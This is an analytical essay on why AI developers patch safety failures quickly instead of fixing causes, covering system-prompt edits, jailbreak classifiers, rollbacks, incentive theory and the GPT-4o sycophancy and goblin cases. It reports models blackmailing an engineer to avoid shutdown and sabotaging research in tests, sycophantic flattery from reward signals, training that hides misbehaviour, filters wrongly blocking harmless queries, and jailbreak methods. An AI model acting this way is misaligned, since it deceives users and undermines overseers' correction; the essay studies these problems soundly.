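# Why AI safety failures get fast patches: incentives at developers, in bug bounties and in publishing

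## What is a fast patch, and what would fixing the cause involve?

In AI safety, a fast patch suppresses a reported failure without changing what caused it. Developers usually ship one within hours to weeks. A cause-level fix changes the cause itself, such as the training data or a choice in the model's design, and tends to take months. Cause-level research is the study of why a class of failures occurs, whether or not a fix follows. Failures range from irritating (a chatbot with a verbal tic) to dangerous (a chatbot that explains how to make a chemical weapon), and developers use the same few kinds of repair for all of them.

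### How developers build a chat model

The repairs available to a developer depend on how it builds and runs a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divides this work into stages. In pretraining, often the stage that needs the most computing power, the model learns patterns from very large amounts of data and becomes a base model with general knowledge. The developer then fine-tunes the base model by training it further on smaller, specially prepared data. Next, it combines the model with other components, such as a user interface and content filters, and releases the result as a product.

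OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the middle of this sequence. OpenAI first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the model produce high-scoring answers more often and low-scoring ones less often. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight of each one shapes how the finished model behaves. Everything after pretraining is commonly called post-training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training techniques.

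Two more components sit outside the trained model. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's message; OpenAI calls one kind a developer prompt. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that detects and blocks risky requests or outputs. A developer can make a repair in any of these components, and the choice of component largely determines how long the repair takes.

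### From the fastest fix to the slowest

Editing the system prompt is the quickest patch. OpenAI did this late on a Sunday in April 2025, the same day it concluded that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. That July, xAI found that its chatbot Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, would search for what the company or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the subject. The company announced that it had "tweaked the prompts". Willison (2025), a software developer who tracks such changes on his blog, identified the most relevant new line as an instruction to answer from independent analysis.

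Users of the app see the effect of such an edit almost at once, and where the developer publishes its prompts, anyone can read the new wording. The edit does not change the model itself. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the page that lists the instructions for its Claude apps, states that updates to them do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. A business that builds on the API therefore does not get the fix unless it writes its own. Instructions can also only partly override what a model learned in training. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that in the newspaper's test, xAI's updates moved Grok to the political right on more than half of the questions, but its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

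A prompt edit may also be a stopgap. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, compared the instructions for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.0 and inferred that Anthropic notices an unwanted behaviour, adds a short instruction against it, and then addresses it in post-training for the next model. Breunig's article for O'Reilly, *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*, reports that the 4.0 prompt contained none of the hot-fixes from the 3.7 prompt, yet the newer model no longer fell for the trick questions they addressed, such as how many Rs are in "strawberry". Anthropic does not confirm the inference there. It is also unclear how deep the later repair went, since a model can learn the right answer to a famous question without getting better at counting letters.

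Filters matter most against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make their own system fail or hiring others to try. Some also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts. If 22 of 200 attempts get the harmful output, the rate is 11%.

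Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives timings for a fast patch. When a jailbreak is reported, the company uses a language model to generate many variations of it, then trains a new classifier on them. Making the classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another one to two hours, though deploying it can add days. Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, which it split in two by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. This was a static evaluation. The red-teamers had not seen the new classifier when they wrote the prompts, so the result doesn't show how well attackers would do once they adapted to it.

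People with harmless questions are the most likely to notice a tighter filter. In the same trial, wrongful blocking rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on specific datasets, including a set of advanced biology questions. The filter also doesn't change what the underlying model can do. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use its models without the real-time classifiers, which would be pointless if the classifiers had changed the models' abilities.

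Designing a new type of filter takes much longer than retraining an existing one. Anthropic estimates that adjusting its classifiers takes one to ten days in many cases, while developing new defence techniques or changing the architecture takes weeks to months. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an example of the longer work. The first generation of these filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computation and made the model refuse slightly more harmless queries. The second generation adds only about 1% to the computation. It first runs a lightweight check on the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. During a month on live traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

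A developer can also roll back, withdrawing the new model and serving an older one. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back the flattering GPT-4o update, a pace it chose to keep the service stable. Every user loses any improvements in the update along with the fault. A rollback doesn't change the training recipe or the tests that let the faulty model through, so the next update can go wrong in the same way unless someone changes them. It also doesn't help when the older model has the same weakness, as with many jailbreaks.

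Fine-tuning on the reported examples changes the model itself. The developer collects cases of the failure, pairs them with good responses and trains on the pairs, so the fix applies wherever customers use the model. The fix usually has to wait for a new version. Between May 2024 and the start of May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, roughly one every two to three months, each with new post-training. It put each candidate update through automated tests, hands-on checks by staff, safety evaluations and a trial with a small group of users. Outsiders may have trouble seeing what has changed. OpenAI conceded that it had explained too little about its changes in its release notes.

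In one case, Anthropic has measured how much such training leaves in place. Its researchers had found that models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in scenarios built like the ones in the test. The average rate of bad behaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, even though the scenarios and the good behaviour were of the same kind as before.

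Training on scenarios like those in the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in this way, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training examples, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. The two models differ in other respects, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training, but it is consistent with the experiments.

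The slowest repair is to find the cause, change the reward signal or training data responsible, and train again. Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible causes of the blackmail: Anthropic's training for good behaviour might have encouraged it by accident, it might have spread from training for other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap. They now attribute the problem largely to a gap. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the blackmail test the model acted on its own with software tools. On their account, when a model meets a situation its safety training did not cover, it falls back on what it absorbed in pretraining, including science fiction about rogue machines.

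That diagnosis suggested repairs that would not have been obvious from a list of reported failures. One was to add tool descriptions to the safety exercises, even though the exercises did not call for tools. Another was to train on a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on the broader audit.

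Fixing the cause can take too long to help the model that needs it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal tic that was traced to a reward signal months after the first sign of it. By then the next model was already in training, so OpenAI added a line to that model's developer prompt instead. Users rarely notice when a cause has been fixed, because all they could observe is that certain failures no longer occur.

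### Patch and cause as ends of a scale

These repairs range from pure patches to fixes of the cause. A practical test is whether a repair also stops variants, meaning new failures that share a cause with one already patched. A pure patch stops only the reported failure. The more unreported variants a repair stops, the closer it comes to fixing the cause.

By this test, a repair's place in the system is a poor guide to its depth. Anthropic's retrained classifier sits outside the model and took under an hour to make, yet it stopped most of a later batch of attacks. The company also reports that defending against one category of jailbreak can protect against entirely different ones. Training on the 10,000 well-behaved transcripts changed the model itself but barely changed the result on scenarios that closely resembled them. The two experiments measured different things, so their percentages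 are not directly comparable, but they are enough to rule out the simple view that training always produces a deeper repair than filtering.

For some failures, a filter is the right tool. Anthropic wants Claude to help with college chemistry homework but refuse to help make chemical weapons. Both tasks draw on much of the same knowledge, so removing it to prevent help with weapons would make Claude worse at helping with homework. Kutasov and colleagues also accept narrow fixes for narrow faults. If a model is susceptible to one specific jailbreak, they consider it sensible to train directly on that jailbreak, but they object to treating a broad failure as if it were narrow.

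In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue that developers patch jailbreaks with "bandaids", each aimed at one mechanism of attack, while many similar attacks still work. They attribute this weakness to two causes. First, developers add safety training to a model that has already learned from other tasks, and no amount of fine-tuning can cover all the inputs such a model can act on. Second, the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one string with no strict boundary between them, so a user can write text that the model treats as an instruction.

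They compare this with memory errors in software, which can let an attacker make a program treat the attacker's data as its own code. Programmers spent decades patching such errors in C and C++, yet memory errors still make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. The lasting remedies are to use a language that rules the errors out or to prove the code correct. Work to that standard is expensive. NASA spends about $30 million a year to keep one 400,000-line program to 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary professional code.

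Williams-King and colleagues argue by analogy. They did not count how many repairs at any developer were narrow, or how often a variant of an attack succeeded after a repair. They also cite a simple attack that kept working on OpenAI's models for 22 months, which suggests that patching is not always quick. Their explanation for the arms race is mainly technical: new attacks take little effort to invent, while defences take a great deal and generalise badly.

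Developers and researchers choose patches partly because fixing the cause is technically difficult and patches are what they know how to make. According to the incentive explanation, rewards also push them towards faster fixes, even where slower work on the cause is feasible.

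## Why would a sensible organisation keep choosing patches?

A fast patch is cheap, and sometimes that is reason enough to choose it. Whether fixing the cause would cost less in the long run depends on how often the failure recurs, how likely the longer project is to succeed, and who pays for each recurrence. Studies of similar choices in factories, hospitals, software firms and government describe several ways capable people can keep paying for repairs after prevention has become cheaper. None of the main studies is about AI, so these mechanisms are only hypotheses about AI developers.

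### What patching costs, and who pays

In an invented example, a chatbot failure returns in a new form each month, and each patch takes 3 engineer-days. A project to find and fix the cause would take 60 engineer-days and have a 50% chance of stopping the failure from returning.

Over n months, patching alone takes 3n days. The project takes 60 days and has a 50% chance of failing, in which case the company has to keep patching, so its expected total is 60 + 1.5n days. The two options are equal when 60 + 1.5n = 3n, which gives n = 40. If the company expects the failure to matter for less than 40 months, patching takes fewer days on average, so managers can choose it without being short-sighted.

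The result changes if the failure also harms people outside the company. Suppose each recurrence does them harm equivalent to 6 days. The total loss per recurrence is then 9 days, and society breaks even when 60 + 4.5n = 9n, after about 13 months. Over periods of 13 to 40 months, patching is better for the company but worse for society. Over two years, for example, the company loses 72 days by patching and would lose an expected 96 with the project, so it patches. When the harm to outsiders is included, the totals are 216 days for patching and 168 for the project. Patching therefore saves the company 24 days but leaves society as a whole 48 days worse off.

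In general, the break-even time is the cost of the project divided by the product of its chance of success and the cost of each recurrence. A better chance of success brings it forward:

| Chance that the project succeeds | Company breaks even after | Society breaks even after |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80 months | 27 months |
| 50% | 40 months | 13 months |
| 80% | 25 months | 8 months |
| 100% | 20 months | 7 months |

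Even a project that is certain to work takes 20 months to break even for the company, and the company may not keep a model in service that long. But the failure can persist in the next model if it uses the same training data or reward signal.

This simplified example assumes that the failure returns at a steady rate, that every patch works, that a failed project teaches the company nothing, and that the project takes effect at once. If the results take three months to arrive, both break-even points come three months later. The example also assumes that an engineer-day is always worth the same, although a day in the week before a release may be worth much more than a day in a quiet month.

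The most doubtful assumption is that anyone knows the chance of success. Managers who have to guess it will find the project hard to defend. If the true chance is only 10%, the company breaks even after 200 months and society after 67, so patching may well be the right choice for everyone.

### Selling first and fixing later

The ability to patch can also affect how many bugs a product has at release. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, built a mathematical model of a software firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Sending a finished patch to another customer costs almost nothing, so a firm with ten million customers pays about as much for a patch as one with ten thousand, but has more to gain from an early release. In the model, a larger market gives the firm a reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and patch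 later. Market size has no such effect on physical goods, because a carmaker that sells twice as many faulty cars has to repair twice as many.

In Arora, Caulkins and Telang's model, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Customers gain from having a useful product sooner, even if it has faults. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) add a competitor. The firm whose product customers value more then releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but it also invests more in patching.

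*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used data on real flaws to compare vendors whose products shared the same flaw, and found that competition affected how long they took to patch it. The paper used time to patch as its measure of quality. This is reasonable for ordinary software, because a patch typically corrects the faulty code, but an AI developer that scored well by patching fast might have repaired very little.

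This difference limits what the 2006 model can explain about AI. It gives a reason to release an AI system with known faults and repair them later, but it does not address the choice between a shallow repair and a deep one. Its conclusion about society may not apply to AI either. If an AI failure can harm people who never used the product, the harm to them from an early release could outweigh the benefit to customers.

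*Patching the Cloud*, a later paper on the same problem, points out that a vendor that runs its software for customers bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude host them for users, which gives these developers an added reason to care about faults. Hosting also lets them patch every user's chatbot at once, whereas a developer that publishes a model for download can't make anyone install a fix.

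### Rewarding the work that managers can measure

Inside a company, the choice between patching and research depends partly on what earns staff a bonus or a promotion. Economists call the person who sets such rewards the principal and the person who does the work the agent. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

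In the model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task. The principal can't observe that effort, only imperfect measures of performance, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with those measures. When the tasks compete for the agent's time, a bonus for one draws effort away from the other. If the principal can't measure the second task at all, the only way to encourage it through pay is to lower the bonus on the first.

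The mathematics shows when this matters. The numerator of the formula for the best bonus rate on the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

Here B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work, and it depends on the agent's costs of effort. The denominator reduces the bonus further if the measure is unreliable and the agent dislikes risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra day of patching is worth 10 to a company but takes half a day from research worth 30 a day. The numerator is then 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, so the company does better with no bonus for patching, even though patches are useful and easy to count.

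Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not how much attention they give to detail, and a job done without any attention to detail is worthless. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for speed, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, because any such bonus would draw all the effort to speed. The proof assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks.

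AI safety work has a similar split. A team that ships a filter can report the attack success rate before and after, whereas a team looking for a cause may have no comparable number for months. If promotions depend on that number, engineers who would gladly have studied the cause have a reason to work on filters. They may also try to improve the number itself rather than the safety it is meant to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating. In a milder case, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like its own blackmail test.

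But a sensible principal in this model would weaken the bonus or divide the work rather than accept too much patching. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when a firm can split many tasks between two people, it should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to the other, with stronger incentives for the first. An AI developer could have one team write patches and another, on fixed salaries, research causes. The distortion would then return only if managers used the patching team's numbers to decide how much money each team received.

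The model therefore predicts that organisations will patch too much mainly when they misjudge their rewards or don't control them. A developer can change its own bonuses, but it can't stop customers and investors from rewarding what they can see.

The evidence in the paper concerns how firms set pay. Fast-food franchisees, for example, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This fits the theory, because the chain owns the long-term value of its own restaurants and doesn't want managers to neglect it. The comparison doesn't show how much unmeasured work suffers when a bonus is strong.

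### How repairs use up the time for prevention

The right rewards may not be enough if nobody has time for the longer project. Repenning and Sterman (2001) examined why companies so often abandoned improvement programmes known to work elsewhere. Their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors.

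Their explanation starts with two ways to raise output. People can spend more hours on production or improve the process so that each hour yields more. Extra hours raise output immediately, but only while people keep working them. An improvement lasts longer, but someone first has to find the root cause of a problem and test a solution.

When output falls short of its target, managers usually press for more production. Staff give up breaks and work overtime until they have no time left to give. Then they spend less time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects. Output rises again, because skipped maintenance rarely causes breakdowns right away. Months later the breakdowns begin and output drops further below the target. Managers press harder, and staff cut still more maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

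The delay makes the trap hard to recognise. In one illustration, managers want six more hours of productive work per person each week. Workers find two hours by wasting less time and take the other four from improvement work. The managers see a gain of six hours and conclude that their staff had been slacking, so they overestimate the effect of pressure on effort by a factor of three. When the process later deteriorates, they apply more pressure.

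Promotions then reinforce the habit, because companies in the trap promote people who rescue late projects, and those people go on to promote others like themselves. The paper's title comes from a car company engineer's description of this culture. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning*, an article on the same research, adds that improving a process is less certain than repairing a defect, and that the uncertainty discourages many people.

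An AI safety team would be in the same position if handling each week's jailbreak reports used up the hours it had set aside to study why the jailbreaks worked. The company in the invented example could always find 60 days for the project if it wanted to, but a team in the capability trap can't find the time, even when everyone agrees that the project's benefits would outweigh the time spent on it.

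Two of the cases describe organisations that moved away from relying on patches. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants' uptime was 10–15% lower. A team turned a computer model of the problem into a game in which staff ran a simulated plant. Players who chose planned maintenance saw costs rise and uptime fall before both improved. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not.

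BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as managers who had played the game had expected. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane. The work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Some of the team had known about the waste for eight years and already knew how to fix it.

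The plants that adopted the programme may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their costs. At Lima, BP announced during the programme that it would close the refinery, which gave the remaining staff an unusual reason to improve it. The butane repair is harder to attribute to such differences, because the team had the knowledge and most of the materials long before it acted.

AI developers may be able to hire more freely than these factories. The trap depends on staff time being short, and a company with a fast-growing budget can add a research team without taking anyone off repairs. New staff need training, though, and good researchers may be scarce.

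Prevention may also be worth less at an AI developer. Repenning and Sterman note that improvements don't last as long in organisations whose products and people change quickly. A fix for the underlying cause of a failure in one model could become obsolete when the company changes its training method. And unlike the butane team, an AI team often doesn't know the solution.

### Patching by people who care about the result

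Nurses have strong reasons to want a hospital to work well, yet they too tend to patch problems. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. Tucker and Edmondson wanted to see how good hospitals handled failures, so they chose all but the first hospital for its reputation for excellent nursing. The sample therefore does not represent hospitals in general.

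The researchers recorded 194 failures. Twenty-eight were errors, such as forgetting to give a patient medication. The other 166 were problems that interrupted a nurse's work, such as missing supplies or broken equipment. In 93% of the problems, nurses did only what they needed to continue caring for the patient. One nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, along with extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen and nobody told the department that supplied it.

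In the remaining 7%, nurses also did something about the cause. Tucker and Edmondson counted even drawing someone's attention to the problem. For example, they counted one nurse's phone call to another unit's manager about a mistake, made so that it wouldn't happen again. Observers who followed a nurse through a shift could have missed a complaint made later, but it would take many such complaints to change the overall result.

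Workarounds also took time. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have prevented. Tucker and Edmondson estimate that this lost time costs a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year.

Most of the problems were not technically difficult, and the nurses worked hard. Nine of the ten whom the researchers watched for a whole shift stayed on afterwards, for an average of 45 minutes without pay. Tucker and Edmondson attribute the pattern to three features that hospitals value: nurses take personal responsibility for solving problems, units run without spare staff, and managers leave nurses to work independently. Seventy per cent of the nurses they interviewed believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own. Seven of nine said they found working around an obstacle gratifying.

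The hospitals thus encouraged patching without paying bonuses for it. The incentive explanation must then also count a manager's approval and the satisfaction of helping the person in front of you. That makes it harder to test, since almost any habit brings some satisfaction.

The 93% figure is not an estimate for AI developers. A nurse usually has no authority over the laundry, whereas an engineer who patches a model may work alongside the people who train it. Public jailbreaks are also hard to hide from the people responsible for the model. A closer parallel to the nurse is a business that builds on someone else's model and adds an instruction to its own system prompt whenever the model misbehaves. Its customers no longer see the fault, and the developer may never hear of it.

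### Why prevention earns little credit

Even when someone prevents a failure, other people may not notice. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness with each county's vote for the president's party in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They accounted for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year. Voters rewarded relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending.

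To estimate the value of preparedness, Healy and Malhotra compared spending on it with later disaster damage in the same county. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles went with a fall of about 0.13% in damage, or 0.11% after they allowed for earlier damage and relief. Even that small percentage is a lot of money compared with the extra spending, because damage averaged $16.5 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, while the federal government spent $195 million a year on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all.

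The government nevertheless spent far more on relief, an average of $3.05 billion a year. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, that had fallen to 5 cents, or 1 cent without grants to fire departments, most of which related to terrorism.

The $15 return is an average from observational data. Counties tend to receive preparedness money after a bad disaster and then suffer less damage simply because their luck returns to normal. Healy and Malhotra allowed for this, but other differences could remain, and the next dollar might achieve less than the average one. Preparedness would still be a good investment if the return were several times smaller.

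Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons for the voters' behaviour. Relief consists mostly of payments to individuals, while preparedness pays mainly for things that a whole community shares, such as flood defences. Journalists cover dramatic rescues more readily than routine precautions. The benefits of preparedness may arrive after the president who paid for it has left office, and some voters may care little about the future. Voters also can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation, so even those who care a great deal about future floods may not know whom to credit for preventing damage. Because the data don't establish how much each reason contributes, the myopia in the paper's title is only one possible explanation.

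It is generally hard to give credit for prevention. Someone who receives a relief payment can compare life before and after it, but to value a flood defence they must compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The car engineer in Repenning and Sterman's study had a similar complaint about his own employer, even though managers there could inspect the machines and records at any time.

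The comparison with voters is imperfect for AI developers. Unlike a departing president, a company that expects to be in business in five years can benefit from its own precautions. Large customers can test a model before they buy it, and they have more reason to do so than a single voter has to study flood policy.

Unlike a county after a hurricane, a developer can also observe some of what would have happened without a fix. It can train two versions of a model, one with the fix and one without, and give both the same tests, much as Kutasov and colleagues did with their blackmail scenarios. But this requires extra training and only covers failures that someone has thought to test for. Customers see only one version, so they have to take the developer's word for what the other would have done.

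## How do release dates decide which fix gets made?

A developer with a release date to meet may not have time to train a second version of a model to test a fix. Changing the reward signal or the training data can help only if the model still has training left. Once training is over, the developer must either patch the model or delay its release. OpenAI has described two failures in enough detail to show how this works: flattery from GPT-4o in April 2025, and a habit of mentioning goblins in several models from November 2025 to April 2026.

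### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained right away that it praised them excessively. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. OpenAI also found more serious behaviour, such as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

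The update had done well in automated tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users with the new version were also more likely to return to the chatbot each day, a measure that had become important to the product team.

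Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy that could confirm or dismiss their impression. OpenAI weighed that impression against good test results and launched the model, a decision it has since called wrong. Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's choice to trust tests and metrics over its testers the biggest mistake of the episode.

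Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally objecting. The claim about the Slack channel comes from unnamed staff, but even by OpenAI's account, the company had some warning and went ahead with the launch.

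Neither account mentions a deadline for this update, so the launch decision is better evidence that measurable results crowd out judgement than that release dates do. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict that effect of measurable results. Timing had more influence on the repair than on the launch.

OpenAI's first repair was an edit to the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. Aidan McLaughlin, an employee, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and that the company had found an "antidote". Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two prompts and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old instruction had not caused the problem and that the edit was a temporary workaround.

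In its first public diagnosis, OpenAI thus blamed the component it could change fastest. But Interconnects, an AI newsletter, pointed out that the update also included new weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder (2025), argued that fine-tuning a model to be sycophantic embeds the behaviour in its weights, so OpenAI could not simply switch it off.

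OpenAI began the rollback on Monday, finished it for free users overnight and planned to finish it for paying users on Tuesday. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. But the March version was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. It removed the worst flattery within days but left a milder form in the default model.

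In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several training changes, which had each looked useful alone, may have combined to produce the flattery. One was an added reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a model trained on their ratings can become more agreeable. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse in some cases.

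Removing this cause may have hurt OpenAI commercially. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in ziyunli's notes *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, attributed much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between two responses. Early versions with a lot of this training had improved little on tests of science or reasoning. If the report is right, similar data made the model both popular and flattering, so OpenAI could not discard it without losing something that users valued.

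### What became of OpenAI's promise

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was a tester's impression. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

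OpenAI made a deeper repair in its next major model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model on 7 August, describes how the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the faster GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

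OpenAI trained the model against a sycophancy score and then reported sycophancy scores, so the model might have improved on the fixed test set partly by learning to score well with the grader. The drop in sycophancy in real traffic is stronger evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a team from Stanford and Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over long conversations. The training fix reached users about 14 weeks after the rollback began, whereas the prompt edit had taken hours.

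OpenAI kept other parts of the promise too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on an update launched on 3 October 2025, for which the company created new test sets. It reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards. By January 2026, OpenAI was announcing small changes, such as an update that month to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, which is recorded in its *Model Release Notes*. It made this change through the system prompt, the same quick method it had used against the flattery.

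It is harder to tell whether OpenAI became more willing to block a launch. It released GPT-5 with known regressions. The faster model did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech, a statistically significant difference, and OpenAI also noted regressions in tests of whether the model prioritised system instructions over users' instructions. OpenAI said it would follow up on both. The release was consistent with its promise, which required it to weigh behaviour problems before a launch but not to block every model that had one. Still, three months after making that promise, OpenAI considered it acceptable to release a model with known faults and fix them afterwards. It did shelve a planned model in September 2026 after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, but that fault was more dangerous than flattery.

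Commercial pressure also worked against the repair. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told OpenAI staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. According to four employees with access to his message, it linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI tried once to remove GPT-4o but kept it because its fans objected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that OpenAI then scheduled the model's retirement for 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day.

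### The goblin habit

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. Its judgement about the harm was reasonable, since mentioning a goblin in an answer hurts nobody, and an investigation would have taken researchers away from other work. But the word count was also an early sign that training had accidentally rewarded something, and nobody could tell from the count alone whether the same mistake had produced other habits that mattered more.

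The company investigated further after GPT-5.4 used the words even more. It found that 66.7% of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose, which produced only 2.5% of all responses. Nerdy's rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt for Nerdy included an instruction to use playful language, which explained some of the difference. To see whether training had added to it, researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs with and without creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

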